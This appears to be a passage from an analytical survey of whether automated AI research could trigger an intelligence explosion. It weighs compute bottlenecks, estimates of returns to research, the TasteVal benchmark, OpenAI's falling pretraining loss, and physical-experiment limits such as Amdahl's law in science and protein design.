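The strongest reply to the original argument is that laboratories run short of experimental results, and compute is only a means of getting them. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Both inputs then grow during an explosion. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling on that pace rises as the software improves.

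Sceptics answer that the useful experiments are close in size to the biggest training runs. An experiment is near-frontier, in this sense, if it uses at least 1% as much compute as the laboratory's largest run. A laboratory with ten times as much compute for experiments as for its largest run can do up to 1,000 of them. Better algorithms don't raise that number if the laboratory keeps the compute for its largest run the same and uses the gains to make the new model more capable. Counting near-frontier experiments also explains how labour and compute could have stayed in balance for a decade, since the largest runs grew along with the supply of chips.

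Davidson responds that this argument would also rule out progress that has already happened. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that supply could support has fallen, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good reason to doubt that near-frontier experiments are the only thing that matters, but it is weaker evidence that laboratories could do without them, because the number of researchers was rising over the same period and may have made up for the drop in experiments.

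### What four laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected estimates of staff numbers, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data cover only 27 company-years because not every company existed or had data for the whole period.

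The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. If companies minimise their costs, the CES formula implies that

ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + σ ln(*w*/*r*),

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. The slope of the line through the data is the estimate of σ.

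Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted raw compute. A 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 28% more compute per employee, so researchers and compute look like easy substitutes. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by training compute, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

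The answers differ because each unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if it could replace people. They also spent a growing share on experiments despite the rising price, as they would if researchers couldn't do without them.

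One statistical result favors the version with near-frontier experiments. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have affected the estimate of σ, but it changed the estimate completely. However, this version also has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the near-zero estimate of σ may reflect the assumption as much as the companies' behavior.

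The estimate for raw compute is also shaky. It stayed above one when Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind's data (2.30) or only the years from 2020 (1.49), but fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, which is hard to accept when an estimate below one would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

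If σ is below one, an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, so much easier that human researchers alone could set one off, which they find implausible. The condition is so strict partly because their model doesn't let better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs. Allowing this would relax the condition for raw compute, but not for near-frontier experiments that grow along with the models.

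### Algorithmic gains that need large scale

Laboratories could avoid near-frontier experiments if small ones led to the same conclusions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the most valuable improvements of the past decade depended heavily on scale. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To trace the sources of that reduction, they trained small models with individual improvements removed and measured how much extra compute each model needed to reach the same performance.

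Together, the tested improvements saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate savings would have given 21.7, but the combined saving was smaller because the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for untested techniques, the total for small models was under 100, far short of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes to see whether the savings grew with size. Most didn't, but the saving from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's language models, did. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a 29th to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold saving. They included a further factor of 3.7 for the discovery that developers had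 been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. They estimated a 3,360-fold saving from all the changes they counted, and these two accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

This supports both main premises of the argument for a compute bottleneck. If the best algorithms help only in large training runs, a laboratory with fixed compute would get less from them. It might also fail to notice them, since a change that looks modest or even harmful in a small model could be valuable in a large one. For example, researchers used small experiments to work out the balance between model size and training text, and larger experiments later showed that the balance was wrong.

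Still, the 352-fold figure is itself an extrapolation from small experiments, on models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It is reliable only if small trials can show how a saving grows with scale, and in that case laboratories can use the same method to find good ideas with little computing power. The most worrying improvement for a laboratory short of computing power would be one that shows no advantage in small models. The transformer isn't an example, because its advantage was clear at small scale, even though the full size of that advantage wasn't.

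Cunningham and colleagues consider what would happen if algorithmic progress depended on scale. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Better algorithms then raise capability only until efficiency matches the available compute, even if AI researchers keep inventing them.

But they also offer a reason to doubt that progress has to work this way. Companies whose compute budgets grew every year had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large budgets. A company stuck with the same chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Rapid self-improvement might then still be possible, in a different direction from past progress. This is plausible, but the record so far is not very encouraging. Many researchers worked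 with small budgets between 2012 and 2023, and the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could identify at that scale were only about 1.5-fold a year.

### Getting more from each hour of compute

The most direct evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* measured experimental research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The AI model under test designed the experiments, while a separate agent, the same for every participant, wrote and ran the code, so a model couldn't score well just by being a good programmer.

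Each of the eight tasks was a small problem in AI development, such as choosing training text or fine-tuning a model, with a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task with the same budget and coding agent, and the best attempt became the human standard. If the expert needed 20 chip-hours to reach a given score and the model needed ten, the model's compute multiplier was two.

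Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while a human expert cost $9,123, mostly in wages.

If a compute multiplier lets AI researchers get *m* times as much from each hour of experiments, *K* in the CES formula rises from 1 to *m* without any new chips, and the ceiling rises by the same factor. At ρ = −0.4, a multiplier of 2.3 would lift the ceiling from 5.7 to 13. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, a fixed supply of chips would support a growing amount of experimentation.

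Models seem able to replace some experiments with thinking so far, though this costs more money. One of the side experiments tested whether models can predict an experiment's result instead of running it. The models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and estimated each score. The best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. In another test, forcing Opus 5.0 to think for longer between experiments made it 1.38 times as efficient with compute and raised the total cost by 53%, although the confidence interval for the efficiency gain (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

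The final score that models reach with the full 40 hours, relative to the expert's, also shows no sign of accelerating. It has doubled only about every 15 months. Models have become much quicker at reaching a good result, but the quality of their best result has kept improving at the same pace. An intelligence explosion would need results well beyond what people have already achieved.

The design leaves out most of what makes near-frontier research expensive. One chip for 40 hours is a tiny amount of computing for a large laboratory, and *TasteVal* provides no evidence on whether small trials predict large ones. Participants ran one experiment at a time, whereas laboratories run many at once. The tasks were set in advance, so nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving, and each had a quick and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus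 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

None of the 540 final model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Those experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. One leading model rarely repeated an experiment. At frontier scale, following up an improvement that was only luck could waste far more compute than a clever design saves.

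### An experiment inside a laboratory

Forecasting models can't resolve this question, because modelers have to assume an answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports a software intelligence explosion in 49% of simulations, but its model deliberately omits the compute used for experiments and includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model, the probability that better research taste alone would produce a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They assumed that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on a single chip, and they call the result a naive extrapolation.

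A laboratory could test directly whether scarce compute slows research. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary labour at random, giving some teams more researchers, some more compute, some both and some neither. Random assignment matters because laboratories normally give their best teams the most chips, which makes it hard to tell how much the chips contributed.

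An experiment with human researchers might not distinguish between plausible values of ρ. The CES formula with equal weights predicts that ten times as much labour would speed up a team 2.4-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2-fold if it is zero. Ordinary differences between teams could easily hide a gap that small. With 1,000 times the labour, the predictions are 4.9-fold and 32-fold. No company can make a team of people 1,000 times larger, but it could use 1,000 times as many AI agents, at least for a small project. Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labour mainly because it is cheaper than human labour, but it would also make the results much easier to tell apart.

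The laboratory would then have to test whether the ideas that did best in small experiments also work in a large training run. This is the expensive part, and Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few companies have enough compute to do it. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a much cheaper substitute, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be informed guesses, and would cover only a doubling, for which the competing theories predict nearly the same result.

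## Whether AI research pays back enough to keep accelerating

Progress could slow even if a laboratory had enough compute to test every idea its agents proposed, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first and can find each idea only once. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

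Economists call this diminishing returns to research. The standard reference is a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Cunningham and colleagues cite it for the finding that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. AI companies have also been adding effort quickly, with staff numbers growing two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

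### Why full automation is not enough

If a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research, making its software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether the next doubling comes sooner depends on how much more research it needs. If it needs 1.5 times as much as the last one, twice as many researchers finish it in three-quarters of the time. If it needs three times as much, they take 1.5 times as long. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

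| Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times | 12 | 18 | 27 | 41 | 61 |

Research is fully automatic in every row, but it accelerates only in the first.

Economists summarise this in a number, *r*, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. It is about 1.7 in the first row, 1 in the second and 0.6 in the third. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate it:

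*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collected evidence on the numerator of this fraction. The efficiency of running image-recognition systems doubled about every 15 months. Training efficiency doubled every four to six months for translation systems and about every eight months for language models. Forethought estimated a doubling time of six months for language models overall, to allow for improvements made after pretraining. It concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put *r* above one. But in one study of algorithms of all kinds, close to half of the algorithm families had barely improved in decades.

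### Three numbers that must multiply to more than one

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so a test for today's companies also has to include how much AI helps. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. It requires that

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

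The first term is *r*. The second is how much more research a company does when its models become more capable, and the third is how much more capable its models become when its algorithms improve. If any of the three is small enough, the loop weakens with each cycle.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They set the third at 6.5, because models have gained about 6.5 points each time training compute rose by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in compute.

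Nobody has measured the second term well, so they leave it as *x* and solve for it:

1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so *x* > 0.15.

Each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The benefit had been close to zero in early 2025, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since then. Spread evenly over those points, the productivity gain is ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% a point. The product is then 0.56, a little over half of what the condition requires.

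Tripling algorithmic efficiency would add about seven points, which would raise research effort 1.9-fold. But the next tripling would take longer, because it would need three times the effort to happen as quickly.

A product below one still speeds up research. If research effort rises by 1%, efficiency eventually rises by 1%, which adds 0.56% to effort, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. A company could therefore progress more than twice as fast as it would without AI's help, and still slow down if it stopped adding chips and staff. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the earlier pace is compatible with a loop of this strength.

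### How easily the answer changes

The fourfold productivity gain is the weakest input. It is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The survey behind it was also published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point difference is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research also uses computing, so more productive staff raise total research effort by less than their own gain. If labour makes up a third of the inputs, quadrupling staff productivity raises total effort by only about 60%.

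Spreading the gain evenly could also make the loop look weaker than it is. AI probably helps research more with each generation, so the most recent points may have been worth far more than 9% each. A fourfold gain is two doublings, and if one of them came in the last four points, those points were worth about 17% each.

The first term is uncertain too. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when they include every part of training and use. The table changes one input at a time.

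| Change to the calculation | Product |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.56 |
| Productivity gain of 1.4-fold to twofold | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Labour is a third of research inputs | 0.19 |
| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 0.21 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| One of the two doublings came in the last four points | 1.13 |

Two of these changes are enough to meet the condition. The tenfold row is probably too generous, because research inputs may also have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Still, the calculation is more useful for identifying missing data than for ruling out that an explosion is under way.

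Even a good measurement of past efficiency gains may not apply to an explosion with fixed hardware. Some algorithms work better in larger training runs, so part of the measured gain comes from the growth in compute. In Davidson's invented example, a company's 2026 model might have needed 3.3 times as much compute with the 2025 algorithms, but at the 2025 scale the new algorithms might save only a factor of 2.5. Davidson considers a correction of this kind small, but it would reduce an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9, so progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

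Whether AI research keeps accelerating also depends on where the gains come from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Automated researchers may be good at improving data, because they can try a filter, train a small model and see whether the filter helps. But the internet has a limited amount of text to filter, and Patel and Han did not test whether artificial text can make up for that limit.

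The product can also exceed one for a while and then fall. Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI cuts one of them to half a unit. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and further work on that stage saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and expect them because AI is much better at improving things that are easy to check, such as the speed of a piece of code, than at designing new kinds of model.

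### More AI researchers, or more that they can do

The three-term condition treats AI's help as one quantity. Tadepalli divides it into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

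If only efficiency improves, the company can run huge numbers of AI researchers, but their progress is limited by how fast people do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, AI can do a growing share of the work, but the same chips are spread across more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both have to exceed one. Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is 3.45, based on METR's time horizons and data on how long research tasks take people. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, so if people still did half the work, one doubling would leave them with a fifth. The estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

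An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability, because the inputs are noisy and describe past AI development. The greatest source of doubt is how fast efficiency is improving. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this rate, and the highest is more than ten times the lowest, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale.

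The model leaves out both training compute and experiment compute. Omitting experiment compute affects the numbers as well as the theory, because Tadepalli divides efficiency growth by the growth in research staff alone, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. Some past progress surely came from the growing supply of chips for experiments, which wouldn't grow in a software-only explosion. If total research inputs tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the efficiency return would be 0.84 and the condition would fail.

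An *r* just above one would also produce a very gradual explosion. If *r* is 1.07 and AI researchers never duplicate each other's work, each doubling of efficiency takes about 4% less time than the one before, so efficiency would have to improve about 40,000-fold before the pace of progress doubled.

### How large an explosion Forethought expects

Forethought asks what would happen after AI had replaced every researcher at a company. It assumes 30 AI systems for each person, all as able as that person and thinking 30 times as fast, with compute held constant. Three estimates drive its results:

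- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which gives progress about a 60% chance of accelerating further.
- Software can become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before it reaches its limits.

Much of the speed in this forecast comes from the initial jump. Forethought based the size of the jump partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who expected total AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast. If the jump is large enough, a company could make several years' progress in one year even with *r* below one.

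The limits also affect progress well before it reaches them, because Forethought assumes that *r* falls steadily with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. An *r* that starts at 1.2 therefore drops to one after a sixth of the doublings to the limit. With the median speed-up, a limit ten orders of magnitude away and no duplicated work, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The seventh takes less than eight days, but by the thirteenth each doubling takes longer than the first.

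Forethought estimates about a 20% chance that an explosion would compress more than ten years of progress into one. Compressing thirty years into one would need a new approach to AI or enormous efficiency gains. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between thinking and compute, so it leaves out the compute ceiling that worries sceptics. But compute would probably keep growing during a real explosion, which would add to progress. Forethought has little confidence in the exact figures, and its estimate of the distance to the limits is largely guesswork.

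### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that seemed to show an acceleration already under way. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how well they predict text before any later training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the model's overall loss is the average over all the words in the test. A lower loss means better prediction.

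*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to 13 of these models, which OpenAI had tested on its own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. So the probability that a typical OpenAI model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

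This doesn't show that the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds. Loss falls when a company uses better algorithms or more training compute, but only better algorithms count towards the return to research. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two effects. Even if better algorithms explained the whole drop, we would still need to know how much research went into them.

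The timing may also be misleading. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and use much larger training runs at once. On the trend that Cotra and colleagues fitted, loss fell by about 0.16 between February 2024 and November 2026, an average of 0.06 a year, which is a little less than three times the old rate. Such a backlog could therefore explain much of the sudden jump, though some acceleration would remain.

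The measurement also has problems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and its models have not all split text into tokens the same way.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that ECI scores of models with downloadable weights still rose at a given loss, about half as fast as the best scores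 overall.

The reverse can happen too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ECI shows no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs. The calibration above measures capability in ECI points, so a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls doesn't imply anything close to a sevenfold change in the loop's strength.

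The ECI has accelerated at other times, and AI researchers may not have been the cause then either. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer on AI, notes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason step by step. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak to explain the first change, so the second could be the same one-off benefit arriving later. If so, METR's data from Anthropic is weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research. Epoch AI also found that one of its four capability measures showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived. That test allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

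### When better AI pays for more compute

Everything so far holds computing power fixed, but a company with better models can sell more and use the money to buy chips. Those chips improve its models further, directly through larger training runs and indirectly through more experiments and more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues take their account of this economic feedback loop from an April 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. In that paper, the strengths of the separate loops add together, so the total can exceed one even when no single loop does.

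Suppose each ECI point raises a company's budget by 5%, an invented figure, and all spending on compute rises in proportion. The software loop contributes 0.56, as before. Larger training runs contribute 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.33. If compute makes up two-thirds of research inputs, more experiments and AI researchers contribute two-thirds as much, about 0.22. The total is about 1.1, above the threshold of 1, so progress accelerates, although the software loop alone would have faded. On these assumptions, the company needs about 4% more budget per point to cross the threshold.

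Even without better algorithms, larger training runs alone could keep AI research accelerating if each point raised the budget by more than about 15%. In practice, investors still finance much of what AI companies spend, based on what they expect to happen, so a budget can grow faster than sales for a while, or stop growing while the models are still improving.

This condition also doesn't cover how long each turn of the loop takes. Cunningham and colleagues expect economic loops to be slower than the software loop. One likely reason is that a software improvement can spread through a company in days, while a new data centre takes far longer to build. Their version also assumes that extra income becomes extra compute one for one. That is reasonable for one rich company but not for the whole industry, because the supply of chips grows slowly.

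For the world economy, the loop looks weak so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. AI companies can grow much faster than that by taking a larger share of other firms' spending, but that share cannot rise forever. Once it stops rising, their budgets can keep accelerating only if AI makes the rest of the economy grow faster too.

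## Physical experiments as a limit on automated science and design

Much of the growth that AI could bring to the wider economy depends on better drugs, materials and machines, which need physical testing. An AI company can test a new training method on chips it already owns, but a chemist with an idea for a catalyst has to make it, run a reaction with it and measure the products.

A physical test needs instruments, such as a furnace or an electron microscope. It uses up reagents, which are the chemicals and biological materials that go into a reaction, and energy to heat, cool and run the equipment. Engineers also need prototypes, which they often destroy to find out when the design fails. Tests can also take time, because cells have to grow or a battery has to charge and discharge a thousand times. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory,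 DeBardeleben (2026) adds that staff may have other work to do before they can switch the instrument on, such as preparing a specimen and passing a safety review.

### A project that is 60% thinking

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 days of thinking (reading, planning and analysing data) and 40 days of physical tests. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the thinking takes 0.6 days and the whole project takes 40.6 days, which is about 2.5 times as fast as before. Making the thinking a million times faster would save only about another 0.6 days.

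In general, if thinking takes a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − *f*). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) gives some idea of the size of *f*. Its economists sorted 207,000 research sessions by scientific task and surveyed 528 researchers. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), AI could take over 27% to 52% of the hours that go into a new piece of research, with a median of 38%, if scientists made full use of its current abilities. Even if AI did that work instantly, research would be only 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

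In a more dramatic scenario from the same study, output in statistics and computer science would rise 15- to 16-fold if AI took over every step that isn't physical, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Under Amdahl's law, a sixteenfold speed-up is possible only if the remaining steps took no more than about 6% of the original time, which limits it to fields with hardly any laboratory work. The economists present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. So far, researchers have hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that suit AI least, which includes most physical ones.

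Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) treats this prediction with caution. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work that AI can't accelerate fits into a tenth of the time the research takes today. Biologists spend far more than a tenth of their time on experiments, so the forecast can be right only if AI also shortens experiments, runs more of them at once or makes many of them unnecessary.

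### Why another formula gives 126

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, are much more optimistic. They combine thinking, *C*, with physical inputs, *P*, which include physical labour and equipment. Total research input is then

*R* = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3.

If thinking increases a thousandfold and physical inputs stay the same, *R* rises by a factor of 1,000^0.7, or about 126. The weight of 0.7 comes from American data, in which labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending.

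The two results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how far thinking can replace tests. Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs the same tests however well its scientists think. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, 1% more thinking always makes up for the loss of about 2.3% of physical inputs, even after thinking has grown a thousandfold. Both formulas are special cases of the CES formula that Davidson applied to compute, with ρ equal to −1 for Amdahl's law and 0 for MacAskill and Moorhouse's. The table gives thinking a weight of 0.7 in both.

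| Increase in thinking | Tests per project fixed (ρ = −1) | Thinking replaces tests (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.7 | 5 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 25 |
| 1,000 times | 3.3 | 126 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | no ceiling |

Neither column is very believable at the bottom. The first is too strict, because scientists with unlimited time to think would surely find that some of their tests were unnecessary. In the second, a millionfold increase in thinking would get about 16,000 times as much research out of the same laboratories, and it's hard to see how chemists could do that without giving up almost all their physical work with chemicals. The weight of 0.7 may also be too high, because the wages of people who prepare samples and repair equipment count as labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI might take over some work that now counts as a non-labour expense, which would raise the weight.

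Progress also grows more slowly than research input, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising *R* to the power of 0.75, which turns the 126-fold increase into an initial speed-up of about 38. On the same assumptions, making technology advance ten times as fast takes 80 times as much thinking, compared with about 21 times if physical inputs didn't matter.

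They also tried a version in which many experiments must happen one after another. Multiplying research effort by ten million then raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, only about 13 times as fast, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that their case is no longer clear in this version, but still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

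One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasons is that total progress is an average over all fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could raise it even if particle physics made no progress. That is a fair point about the average, but a patient who needs a new drug gains little from a century of progress in mathematics. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive, which would reduce its effect on overall growth.

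### Ideas waiting for a test

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should pile up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues looked for this in *AI in Science* (2026), using a survey of 637 scientists in Britain and the United States and data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's interview with Codreanu, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026).

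The scientists also reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Although this gain is modest, many scientists are already falling behind with their testing.

Still, these are scientists' own impressions, and a longer list of ideas doesn't prove that laboratories have become the bottleneck. Some of the extra hypotheses may not be worth testing, and others may need only a computer. The scientists also spend substantial time checking AI's output, which delays research even when no experiment is needed.

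### Testing proteins designed by AI

Protein design is a good test case because AI can now do most of the thinking. The usual aim is a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, for example to block a molecule involved in a disease. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes binders for five targets. GPT-6.2 designed their shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test.

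Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 attached to their targets, a success rate of 10.9%, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, though the comparison is fair only if the targets were equally hard. GPT-6 did far better in a second experiment, where it started from six working nanobodies (small antibodies) and rewrote parts of them. Of the 182 new sequences, 128 attached to their targets, a success rate of 70%.

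Anthropic ran a larger trial in which Claude models used open-source design software with no human input into design decisions. Each campaign lasted 24 to 48 hours and produced 30 ranked designs per target. Outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins, and 354 of the 1,320 designs (27%) bound their targets. Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories, reports that 95% of the designs could be produced. It measured each design's binding at five concentrations, then repeated the measurements.

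Design is also getting cheaper. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) puts the computing budget at up to $10,000 per target, or about 2,500 hours on an H100. For 30 designs, that is at most $333 each. Claude has since sped up more than 30 such design and prediction models about fourfold, which would cut the computing cost to around $83 per design.

The saving on the whole project is smaller. Suppose that making and measuring one protein costs $200, an invented figure. Making the computing four times cheaper then cuts the cost per design from $533 to $283, a little under half. At a success rate of 27%, each binder costs about $1,050, and free computing would reduce that only to $740. Faster computing would also save little time. If the laboratory takes three weeks, a two-day design campaign is less than a tenth of the cycle.

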